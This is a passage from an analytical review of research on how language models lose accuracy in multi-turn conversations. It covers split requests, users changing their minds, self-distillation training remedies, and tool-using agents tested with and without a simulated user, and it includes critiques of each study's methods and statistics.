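The user's fragments are the same in both columns, so the gains come from removing the model's own text. The gains are large for Actions and math, and small for the other two tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* ran a similar test on five models, replacing each earlier reply with "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 2.7 points, although the models had lost an average of about 19 points between FULL and SHARDED. Scores rose 22 points on actions but fell 13 on code, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

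The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than in FULL. In 64 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements would have happened anyway, since rerunning a failed conversation sometimes succeeds. But when the researchers compared edited and unedited reruns of 40 of the Qwen3 14B conversations, the edited ones scored 8.5 points higher on average. So the model's own replies cause some of the loss. They explain much of it for Actions, but in code they are more often useful.

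### Repeating the request and lowering the temperature

Repeating details might help if models lose track of them over several turns, so Laban and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the code, database, actions and math tasks. RECAP adds a final user message to a SHARDED conversation, telling the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and listing all the shards. SNOWBALL repeats all the earlier shards each time it reveals a new one.

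A remedy's success can be expressed as the share of the gap it recovers:

$$R = \frac{\text{score with the remedy} - \text{SHARDED}}{\text{FULL} - \text{SHARDED}}$$

| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

SNOWBALL recovers 31 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's gap and 18 per cent of GPT-4o's. RECAP recovers about half for each, but it is less realistic because a developer cannot know which message will be the customer's last, and because it gives the model another attempt after telling it that it has failed. Even with the whole request in its latest message, GPT-4o scored 76.6 under RECAP, against 90.9 when the same list came in CONCAT with nothing before it. This fits the evidence that the model's earlier replies lower its accuracy.

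Laban and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, adding a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The average score rose by about 1 point, with a gain of 7 points on Code and a loss of 6 on Actions.

Lowering the temperature made single-message answers much more consistent but had little effect on conversations. On 40 instructions with 20 runs each, GPT-4o's unreliability in FULL fell from 17.8 points at a temperature of 1 to 2.8 at 0. In SHARDED, it was still 29.7 with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at 0. Even at 0, hosted models don't always give the same output, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

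### The intent-mismatch objection

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that scores fall, but they attribute the drop to models misreading what the user wants rather than to a loss of ability or reliability. They argue that training rewards a helpful guess over repeated questions, so a model fills the gaps in a vague request with whatever an average user would want. When the user sends the next fragment without objecting, the model takes this as approval of its guess.

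They express the argument as a sum over the possible intentions *I* behind a conversation *C*, where *R* is the reply:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

They expect a model's ability to carry out a known request, $P(R \mid I)$, to stay the same, and they think its ability to work out the request from the conversation, $P(I \mid C)$, is what fails. They add that larger models cannot fix this, because more computation cannot restore information the user has left out.

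To test this, they put a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the transcript and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator works from a short list of rules that another model has derived by comparing failed conversations with the successful single-message versions. Its results on the four right-or-wrong tasks were:

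| Model | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(Liu and colleagues report GPT-5.2's FULL average as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.) Simpler aids helped much less. With GPT-4o-mini, summarizing the conversation raised the score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

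The mediator clearly helps, but the original experiment counts against Liu and colleagues' explanation of why. By the last turn of a SHARDED conversation, the user has provided all the necessary information, since models do nearly as well on CONCAT, which contains the same shards, as on the original question. Missing information therefore can't explain a bad final reply, though it can explain a bad second one.

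CONCAT, which gives the model the user's shards as a list, also does better than the mediator. On those four tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with CONCAT and 73.9 with the mediator. These scores come from two studies, but the model's FULL scores in them are almost identical, at 86.8 and 86.9. The list uses no information about the user's habits, and there were no personal habits to learn because one language model played every user.

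The mediator may work mainly by discarding the assistant's replies. One of the rules Liu and colleagues print for it is to collect details only from the user and ignore what the AI wrote. Zheng and colleagues did something similar when they deleted Qwen's replies without changing how the user expressed the request.

Liu and colleagues also reanalyse the original results to support the claim that scale doesn't help. They describe the relative loss as "remarkably constant", at about 60 per cent, but that figure is the share of the FULL score that models keep, so the loss is about 40 per cent. The loss also varies, from 34 per cent for Llama 4 Scout to 50 per cent for OLMo 2.

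The claim in "Lost in Conversation" that the models can still do the tasks is better supported, since the aptitude figures also suggest it. The paper is probably also right about the simulated user, which rarely corrects a wrong guess. A real customer who saw a playlist of the wrong artist would say so, so the measured loss may be too large for customers who object quickly.

### Training models to keep their single-message accuracy

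Several groups in 2026 tried to remove the gap by training models with self-distillation, using each model's own single-message answers as the standard. Ordinary distillation trains a small model to reproduce the output probabilities of a stronger one. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, and here the teacher sees an easier version of the task.

Chen and colleagues first train the model on example conversations in which the assistant briefly asks for missing details and answers only at the end. The model then holds its own conversations about sharded math problems. At the last turn, a frozen copy of the original model gets all the shards in one message, and the training moves the model's probability for each token of the answer towards the copy's.

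| Model | CONCAT before training | SHARDED before | SHARDED after | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The recovered share here is measured against CONCAT instead of FULL. The smallest model's gain came with a 7.6-point drop in its CONCAT score. The other models lost at most 4.4 points on single-message problems.

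Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6 after the first training stage alone. Adding the second stage raised the score to 60.0 when the middle replies came from a script, and to 71.7 when the model wrote them itself. The share of its conversations that ended with no answer fell from 22 to 3 per cent.

After brief additional training on 45 to 201 examples, the same models also improved on the other tasks. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45.0 to 84.9 on Actions, near its CONCAT score of 89.6. Instructions alone were much less effective. Telling the model to wait until it had every value lowered Llama's math score from 44.7 to 31.3, though it raised Phi-4's from 61.2 to 67.9. All five models scored lower when GPT-4o-mini decided when the assistant could answer.

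Zheng and colleagues aim their training at the middle of the conversation. At each middle turn, the teacher sees the user's messages so far with the model's own replies deleted, so the student learns to reply as if its earlier guesses weren't there. At the last turn, the teacher also sees a complete restatement of the task. A share of the training steps uses ordinary single-message prompts, to preserve what the model could already do. They trained Qwen2.5 7B separately for each task:

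| Task | FULL before training | SHARDED before | SHARDED after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 89.1 | 70.5 | 82.5 |
| Actions | 82.2 | 17.8 | 46.8 |
| Database | 61.2 | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| Code | 84.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| Average | 79.3 | 52.8 | 66.1 |

Training halved the average gap to the original FULL score, from 26.5 points to 13.2, and the FULL score barely changed, ending at 78.6. Three other training methods reached SHARDED averages of 53.0 to 57.6. The new method reached 61.6 without its middle-turn part, which teaches the model to write better early replies, so that part accounts for about a third of the gain.

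Before training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 58.9 on sharded math in the first study, 26 points below its single-turn score, and 70.5 in the second, 19 points below. Chen and colleagues used the 103 problems from the original experiment, while Zheng and colleagues sharded a full test set of 1,319 and used a different simulated user. The size of the loss therefore depends a good deal on the choice of problems and simulated user.

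Actions, the task closest to a booking assistant's work, has the largest remaining gap in Zheng and colleagues' results, at 35 points. In both studies the users were cooperative and, apart from one small trial by Chen and colleagues, never took back anything they had said. The models only had to write API calls, not run them or deal with the results.

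## When the user changes the request during the conversation

The simulated customers in the split-request tests reveal details slowly but, unlike real customers, rarely change what they want. Someone who asked for a restaurant in New York may decide on Brooklyn, or find a place and then want to book it. Tack and colleagues tested nine models on conversations where the request changes. All nine did worse on maths, database and web-search questions than when the same request came in one message.

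### Building a conversation backwards

Changed requests are hard to test because someone has to work out the correct answer to the user's final request. Tack and colleagues avoid this by ending each scripted conversation with an existing benchmark question, whose answer is known, and inventing the turns that lead up to it.

They describe a request at turn *t* by its task $f_t$, its details $C_t$, and the details $R_t$ that the user has mentioned so far. Three kinds of change can happen between turns:

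| Change | Restaurant example | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Detail revealed | The user wants a restaurant in New York and now adds that they are vegan | $R_t$ grows, and $f_t$ and $C_t$ stay the same |
| Detail revised | The user wants Brooklyn instead of New York | One value in $C_t$ changes |
| Task switched | The user wants to book a table instead of finding a restaurant | $f_t$ changes, and shared details carry over |

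Suppose the benchmark question is a request to book a vegan meal in Brooklyn. GPT 5.1 separates the task (booking) from the details (vegan, Brooklyn). It then writes a wrong value for one detail, such as New York instead of Brooklyn, and an earlier task that shares some of the details, such as finding a restaurant. A program orders the pieces so that the wrong value comes before its correction and the user switches tasks only after giving every detail of the current one. By the last turn, the user has stated the whole benchmark question over several turns.

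GPT 5.1 also screens the results by answering both the original question and the version rebuilt from the task and details. An item is kept if the two answers agree or if the answer to the rebuilt version matches the benchmark's. A similar check makes sure details invented for the earlier task don't affect the final answer. This screening favours questions GPT 5.1 answers consistently, so the remaining items are probably easier than the benchmarks they come from.

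### Six changes in seven turns

In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, which makes up to seven turns. Tack and colleagues used 200 grade-school maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 web-search questions and 50 software repairs, in which the model has to fix a reported fault in a real program. These are the percentages correct in one message and in the conversation:

| Model | Maths | Database | Web search | Software repair |
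|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
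| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The maths losses are far too large to be chance, but many of the others, taken individually, could be. For example, GPT 5.5's fall from 86 to 80 on software repair is a difference of three tasks. However, every model lost accuracy on both database queries and web search, which is very unlikely to be chance.

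The maths losses are oddly similar across models. All nine lost between 16 and 22 points, and GPT 5.5 lost slightly more than GPT 5.1. If some of the constructed conversations were ambiguous, every model would fail on roughly the same ones, which would produce similar losses. Tack and colleagues don't report whether the models failed on the same problems, which would help test this explanation. Ability does matter below a certain size, though. GPT 5.4 and its mini version did about equally well in the conversations, while GPT 5.4 nano lost far more accuracy despite a similar score on single messages.

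Running the test with one kind of change at a time shows which ones do the damage. These are GPT 5.5's scores:

| Changes in the conversation | Maths | Database | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Revisions and switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
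| All three kinds | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

On maths, models lost 3 points when the user revealed details, 2 when the user revised them, and more than 11 when the user switched tasks. Switching was also the most harmful single change for database queries. A switch makes more of the earlier conversation irrelevant, but the model still has to carry some details over. Models did worse when the user revealed or revised something after the switch than when the switch came last.

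Web search does not follow the pattern. GPT 5.5 lost 19 points with two reveals alone, but only 8 with all six changes together. One reason may be that the models could make up to 50 searches per turn, so a seven-turn conversation allowed more than twice as many searches as a three-turn one.

Booking data suggest that users' corrections add fairly little to the loss of accuracy. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested how well nine models, mostly small or older, extracted the date, time and party size from restaurant reservations. On average, they got all three right 98 per cent of the time when the reservation came in a single message. This fell to 86 per cent in conversations where the only complication was small talk, and to 85 per cent in those where the customer changed their mind, so most of the loss occurred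 even without a revision.

Changing the request may do more harm when the task is ranking search results. *TRIAD* (2026), which tests systems that search with both text and images, found that rankings were worse in conversations than for single requests in 39 of 40 comparisons. The loss was concentrated in conversations where the user revised a condition. Keeping only the last message made the rankings even worse, because earlier conditions often still applied.

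### Why GPT 5.5's three points don't mean the problem is solved

The 15 models that Laban and colleagues tested lost an average of 27 points on maths problems split across turns, with losses ranging from 15 to 37. GPT 5.5 lost 3 points when the user revealed details over three turns. Both tests use the same maths benchmark, but the smaller loss does not by itself show that newer models have learned to handle incomplete requests.

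The two tests differ too much to compare their results directly. Laban and colleagues' user gives at most one piece of the problem per turn, whereas Tack and colleagues' user can give several details at once and has only two further turns to add the rest. The tests also use different problems, and GPT 5.1 screened one of the two sets. Laban and colleagues count the best answer from any turn, while Tack and colleagues count only the last. These differences don't all bias the comparison in the same direction.

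Newer models still lose accuracy on requests split the original way. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated its test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33 per cent, compared with 39 per cent before. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 95 on whole maths problems and 77 on split ones. Luna is smaller than the top-range successors to GPT 5.5, but the difference between an 18-point gap and a 3-point gap is more likely to come from the setup than from the model.

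### Scores of zero on software repair

GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved none of the 50 software tasks in conversation. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that could still solve one task in ten would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of failing all 50.

The models could also repair software. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives their scores on all 500 benchmark tasks, each run with the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, which lets a model run commands in a code repository. GPT 5.1 solved 69.8 per cent of the tasks, Grok 4.20 solved 72.2 per cent and Mistral Large 3 solved 41.4 per cent.

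Tack and colleagues adapted this program for conversations. Each time the model submits its work, it gets the user's next scripted message, until the script runs out. The model may make 100 tool calls per turn, and several models used them all. GPT 5.1 spent most of its calls searching and reading files, and fewer than 4% of them edited code or ran anything. It scored 50 with reveals alone and 62 with revisions alone, but 0 when the conversation included a task switch. Possibly, the invented earlier task led it to look for something it never found, and it ran out of calls before reaching the real request.

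Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 72 and 76, got 200 calls per turn because they hit the limit more readily. The three models with zeros stayed at 100 calls, so the column mixes two different tests. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, allows 250 steps per task by default in a similar setup. At 100 calls per turn, a seven-turn conversation allows far more, 700 in all, but unused calls don't carry over to other turns.

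So a zero here measures whether a model finishes each turn within 100 calls, which is useful to a company that pays for every call. It is weak evidence of whether the model understood the changed request, and it distorts any average. The mean loss on software repair is 29 points across all nine models, but 9 points without the three zeros.

Other experiments show how much a limit can matter. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran coding tasks that had timed out, allowing twice the time, and 26 of the 32 reruns they could score succeeded. In *EpiBench*, a 2026 test of research assistants, raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls improved success and sharply reduced the number of runs that hit the limit. Going from 10 to 15 changed little, so the remaining failures had other causes. Testing the software conversations at several limits would show how much of the loss remains once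 models have room to finish. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), where most failures also ended at a limit, recommends publishing the budget and the share of runs it cut short alongside every success rate.

### Extra turns without a change of request

A conversation with more changes usually also has more turns. To separate the two, Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.1 maths conversations in which the user sometimes repeated a message without changing anything:

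| Conversation | Turns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | 98.0 |
| One reveal, one revision, one switch | 4 | 87.0 |
| The same, plus three repeats | 7 | 87.5 |
| Two reveals, two revisions, two switches | 7 | 82.0 |

Adding three repeated turns made no difference to accuracy, but adding three changes to the request lowered it by 5.5 points compared with the repeated turns. Tack and colleagues conclude that the loss comes more from changes in the request than from the number of turns.

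The control is useful, but it covers only one model and one easy benchmark. The 5.5-point difference is 11 problems out of 200, which is near the edge of what chance could produce. The control also compares four turns with seven, so it can't rule out a loss between one turn and two. Repeating a message may itself help, since it puts part of the request nearer the end. The result conflicts with BOULDER, where adding turns lowered every model's accuracy.

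### Restating the request

A model might fail because it has lost track of what the user now wants, or because it knows but works on the wrong thing anyway. Tack and colleagues tested the first possibility directly by having GPT 5.1 state the user's current request after each turn of a maths conversation. A second model compared its statement with the real request:

| Kind of change | After one | After two |
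|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99 | 98 |
| Revision | 98 | 96 |
| Task switch | 89 | 82 |

Task switches cause the most trouble here too, which suggests that the model often fails to notice what the new task is. The two measures don't match exactly, since GPT 5.1 got 87 per cent of the answers right after two switches but stated only 82 per cent of the requests correctly. The judge may have been strict, or the model may have recovered by the last turn.

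They also tried two kinds of reminder with GPT 5.5 on database queries. One adds a fixed sentence to each message, telling the model to list all applicable conditions before it answers. The other restates the request. For example, when a user writes only that they want a count instead of a list, this reminder adds that the count is of customers who are female, were born before 1950 and live in the district of Sokolov.

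Both helped. After two task switches, the full restatement raised accuracy from 65 to 75, compared with 80 for a single message. The last message then contained the whole request, so the remaining 5-point gap must come from something else in the conversation, such as the old requests or the model's answers to them, or from chance. A real assistant would have to work out the restatement itself, because here it comes from the script.

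Extra reasoning made little difference to GPT 5.1. It scored 83.0 on the maths conversations without a reasoning trace and 82.0 with one, and on database queries the trace raised its score only from 64 to 66. A hidden trace seems to help much less with working out which parts of the conversation still apply than with the short, chatty replies in BOULDER, where it looked like the obvious remedy.

### Accepted and rejected changes

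A user can also suggest a change and then drop it, which leaves the request as it was. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* compares this case with an accepted change on the same tasks. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, takes 414 of Laban and colleagues' split instructions for code, database queries, API calls and maths, and adds two user messages partway through each one.

In one problem, a chef buys 4 bags of onions. Each weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. The user has just given the number of bags when the conversations diverge:

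| Conversation | The two added messages | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | None | $300 |
| Clarified | Two questions about why the number of bags matters | $300 |
| Rejected change | The user suggests 2 bags, then drops the idea | $300 |
| Accepted change | The user suggests 2 bags, then confirms it | $150 |

The user then gives the weight and the price, and only the last reply counts. The single-message controls include the original problem, the changed problem stated directly, and the original problem followed by a suggestion that the user accepts or rejects. If changed problems were simply harder, the second control would show it. These are the average scores of eight models:

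| | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Changed request, stated directly | 90.9 | – |
| Clarified | – | 51.0 |
| Accepted change | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Rejected change | 84.2 | 47.4 |

Splitting the request across messages lowers accuracy by 36 points, far more than anything the user does afterwards. The database questions account for much of this drop, but their scores look suspicious. Five of the eight models, from Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, got 45 or 46 of the 107 split questions right, although each had solved at least 99 of them when they were asked in one message. This shared ceiling may mean that many of the questions become ambiguous when split. That ambiguity would exaggerate the drop from splitting but should affect the four conversations about equally.

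Two clarifying questions that leave the request unchanged lower accuracy by another 4.4 points. This is the opposite of what Tack and colleagues found with repeated messages. The results may differ because a question about why the number of bags matters gives the model something new to discuss, unlike a repeated message. An accepted change lowers accuracy only about 1 point more than the clarifying questions do, and a rejected one lowers it 3.6 points more. The decision itself therefore accounts for only part of the 5.6- and 8.1-point drops.

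Small models account for much of the loss in the single-message controls. The eight models lost 249 correct answers when a rejected suggestion was added, and 161 of those losses came from Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9 out of 414. Replies to single messages were also limited to 1,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 in conversation, so some longer answers may have been cut off.

### Old values in new answers

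The researchers looked at replies that were right in the uninterrupted conversation and wrong after a change. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 a task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each does 20 tasks. The user suggested paying Jairus $0.90 and then withdrew the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and calculated a difference in earnings of $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the reverse mistake when a user raised a car payment from 20 to 21 per cent of a $2,400 paycheck and the model still deducted 20 per cent.

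Across ten models, the rejected value appeared in 446 of 748 new errors (60 per cent), and the replaced value appeared in 201 of 649 new errors after an accepted change (31 per cent). The researchers conclude that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it still applies. The examples support this well, but the percentages are less convincing. The count includes mentions in explanations and code comments, so it would include a reply that correctly notes the withdrawn suggestion and then makes an unrelated mistake. The researchers also give no matching figure for correct replies.

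Many of the new errors probably aren't due to the change. Judging by the ten models' scores, there were 403 fewer right answers after rejected changes. Since 748 answers went from right to wrong, about 345 must have gone from wrong to right. After accepted changes, the net loss was 207, and about 442 answers went from wrong to right. Each conversation ran separately, so much of this movement in both directions is probably ordinary variation between runs.

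Accuracy falls further when the user makes repeated suggestions. On the 372 tasks that allowed four different suggestions, four models lost an average of 20.8 points after the user proposed and rejected four changes, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of clarification. The first round caused the largest drop.

Wu and colleagues tested coding agents that saw the whole message history before starting work, so the agents had not already answered an earlier version of the request. They succeeded in 78.8 per cent of runs when the requirements came once, in final form, 81.1 per cent when a later message replaced an earlier requirement, and 80.3 per cent when a later message cancelled one. With only five tasks, these differences aren't meaningful, but there is no sign of an average loss.

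Wu and colleagues instead stress that, of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct version, 35 failed with at least one of four equivalent histories. But each agent had four chances to fail. If every run succeeded independently 79 per cent of the time, 61 of the 100 cases would fail at least once. The real agents were more consistent than that because some tasks are easy for some agents, but the 35 failures can't be attributed to the histories without a comparison to four plain reruns of the direct version.

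### Training on the request that still applies

Tack and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, on their own maths conversations. After fewer than 50 training steps, Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 64 to 76 per cent in conversation and from 94 to 95 per cent on single messages.

The remedy in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* builds on the self-distillation methods that Chen and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues used for split requests. The teacher is again a copy of the model that gets the whole request in one message, but that message now depends on whether the user accepts or rejects the change. If the user rejects it, the teacher gets the original problem with 4 bags of onions, and if the user accepts it, the teacher gets the problem with 2.

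The researchers trained four models separately on each kind of task, using only problems that the teacher could solve in both versions. For comparison, they also trained the models in the ordinary way, to copy the teacher's correct answers:

| Conversation | Before training | Ordinary training | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Clarified | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
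| Accepted change | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Rejected change | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

Self-distillation raised the average score from 40.3 to 51.1, with the largest gain, 21 points, on API calls. It helped least with rejected changes, the problem that distinguishes this benchmark from earlier ones. Before training, the models scored 14.6 points lower after a rejected change than in an uninterrupted conversation, and after training they scored 20.9 points lower. They had become better at split requests in general, but a suggestion that the user had withdrawn still misled them. On maths problems with a rejected change, Qwen3 8B fell from 38 to 23 per cent.

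## Agents with tools, with and without a user to talk to

Most of the tests described so far score what a model writes. When an assistant has working tools, experimenters can instead score the result of its actions, such as whether a customer's phone has a signal at the end of a support call. They can also remove the user and have the model do the same job alone. Models do much better alone, provided they get the information the user would have given them.

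### A phone repair with and without the customer

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes 114 telecom support tasks, each combining two to nine faults. For example, a customer's phone might show "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose. The benchmark extends τ-bench, whose simulated shop and airline customers could only talk.

Here the customers have tools too. The agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, has 13 tools for the phone company's records. GPT-4.1 plays the customer and has 30 tools for a simulated phone. Only the customer can turn off airplane mode or reinsert the SIM card, so the agent has to explain what to do. At the end, a program checks the state of the phone.

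In the printed conversation for this task, the customer sends seven messages. The agent asks for the account details, then has the customer check the connection, turn off airplane mode, check the SIM card and reinsert it. The customer makes four tool calls and the agent makes one.

In the no-user mode, the agent gets all 43 tools and a written ticket with the customer's name, phone number and problem, along with what would count as a repair. It makes eight tool calls and fixes the phone without writing to anyone.

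Removing the conversation also changes the information and instructions the agent receives. The ticket supplies facts that the agent would otherwise have to ask for. Barres and colleagues also reword the support manual, so that an instruction to ask the user to do something becomes an instruction for the agent to do it. The agent also reads the phone's output directly. When the customer checked the connection, the output showed that airplane mode was on and the SIM card was invalid, but the customer mentioned only airplane mode and the missing signal. The agent needed another exchange to find the invalid SIM card, which it could see immediately in the no-user mode.

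Barres and colleagues report the drop for two OpenAI models from 2025, with four runs of each task:

| Model | No user | With a user | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 52% | 34% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | about 67% | 42% | 25 points |

Both models lost more than a third of their successes when they had to talk to a user. The no-user agent had three times as many tool schemas in its prompt, so if long lists of tools lower accuracy, the conversation lowers it by more than these figures indicate.

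### Reasoning errors and communication errors

A third mode, called Oracle Plan, keeps the customer but gives the agent the full sequence of tool calls that solves the task, including the calls the customer must make. The agent only has to guide the customer through it.

Barres and colleagues use the three modes to separate the difficulty of reasoning from that of communication and coordination. In the no-user mode, the agent still has to diagnose the problem but does not have to communicate, so they attribute the drop from this mode to the normal one to communication and coordination. With the plan, the agent still has to communicate but has little left to diagnose, so the improvement reflects the difficulty of reasoning. Both models did better with the plan, and o4-mini gained more than GPT-4.1.

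This method compares success rates and does not classify individual errors. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are critical bottlenecks beyond reasoning, but by their figures reasoning accounts for at least as many failures. GPT-4.1 failed 66 of every 100 runs with a user and would have failed about 48 without one. For o4-mini, the figures are 58 and 33. The two sources of failure may also interact, because a model struggling with the diagnosis may give the customer worse instructions.

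Success fell as tasks got longer, both with and without a user. With a user, it was close to zero for repairs that needed more than seven actions. The gap between the two modes shrank from 30 or 40 points on short repairs to under 20 on long ones, but this is weak evidence that conversation matters less in long tasks, because success with a user was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

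A more detailed manual, with steps for each kind of fault, slightly improved both models in the normal and no-user modes. It made them worse when they already had the plan, perhaps because they had to reconcile two sets of instructions.

### Knowledge given, available on request, or withheld

The no-user mode both gives the agent the customer's information and removes the customer. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) separate these changes in *AppWorld-UL* by running the same 516 tasks under three conditions. The agent has about 475 functions for working in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, such as Amazon and Spotify.

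The researchers changed tasks with complete instructions so that the agent would need the user's input. In one, the user wants a workout note attached to an email, but there are two, one with a workout plan and one about motivation. In another, the user asks for an alarm four days before a flight, but that time has already passed. Other tasks require the agent to get the user's approval before it acts.

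A language model plays the user and works from a short list of questions and answers. It answers if the agent's question matches one on the list and otherwise tells the agent, for example, to decide for itself. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed by writing code to operate the apps:

| What the task needs from the user | Tasks | Answers given at the start | Answers available on request | Answers withheld |
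|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing detail | 102 | 83.3 | 38.2 | 24.5 |
| A new goal, because the original is impossible | 102 | 80.4 | 61.8 | 8.8 |
| Confirmation | 102 | 76.5 | 58.8 | 22.6 |
| Two or three of these | 210 | 75.2 | 25.7 | 4.3 |
| All tasks | 516 | 78.1 | 41.8 | 12.8 |

The withheld condition checks that the tasks need the user. An agent that has to choose between two workout notes will sometimes guess right, which helps explain the 24.5 per cent in the top row.

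Both conditions contain the same information, so the drop from 78.1 to 41.8 comes from having to get it through conversation. The agent has to notice that something is missing, ask a question the user can answer, and apply the reply without forgetting the rest of the task.

Part of the 36-point difference comes from the scoring. When answers are available on request, a task counts only if the agent also asked every necessary question, so an agent that guessed the right note without asking would fail. The other two conditions have no such rule. GPT-5.5 scored 12.8 per cent with answers withheld, which suggests how much the rule could matter. If it also completed 12.8 per cent of tasks by luck or inference when answers were available on request, and got no credit for any of them, counting those tasks would raise its score to about 55 per cent, still 23 points below its score with answers given.

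The main problem seems to be that the agent often doesn't ask. Each task with a missing detail has one necessary question, and GPT-5.5 asked it in 51 per cent of them. When it did ask, it completed about 75 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83 per cent when it had the answer from the start. For impossible goals, it asked in 80 per cent of tasks and completed 77 per cent of those, compared with 80 per cent when it had the answer from the start. The tasks in which it asked may have been easier, but the size of the difference suggests that noticing the problem is harder than using the reply.

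Chen and colleagues read the failures and found that some agents never noticed a problem, while others noticed one but made up the missing detail. Some asked questions too vague to answer, lost track of the original request after the user replied, or asked several things at once and matched the answers to the wrong questions.

The 78.1 per cent is also an imperfect baseline, because GPT-5.5 completed 85.3 per cent of the original tasks, before the researchers changed them. Some changes added steps, such as finding the right playlist before copying songs from it. The agent also received the answers as a separate list, which it had to combine with the instruction.

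### Switching off the user's replies in coding tasks

Experimenters who remove the user without handing over the user's knowledge get the opposite result from τ²-bench. King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, turned 500 software repairs into conversations that open with a vague request. A simulated user who has read the full fault report answers the agent's questions. On a sample of 50 problems, they replaced every answer with a notice that the user was unavailable:

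| Model | User replies | User unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 44% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 38% | 26% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 42% | 32% |

All four models did worse without a user, although a 10-point drop is only five problems. The comparison corresponds to the last two columns of the AppWorld-UL table, so it measures how much the user's answers help. Measuring the loss from conversation would also require testing the agents on the same program repairs with the full report provided at the start.

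GPT-5 solved fewer of these problems than GPT-5-mini when the user was available, and King and Flanigan think this was partly because of its questions. In one conversation about a simple code fix, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions and the user answered two. It did not repeat an unanswered question about how the program should handle bad input, and it wrote code that ignored bad input, although the user wanted an error message. GPT-5-mini asked two clear questions.

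### Searching documents over several turns

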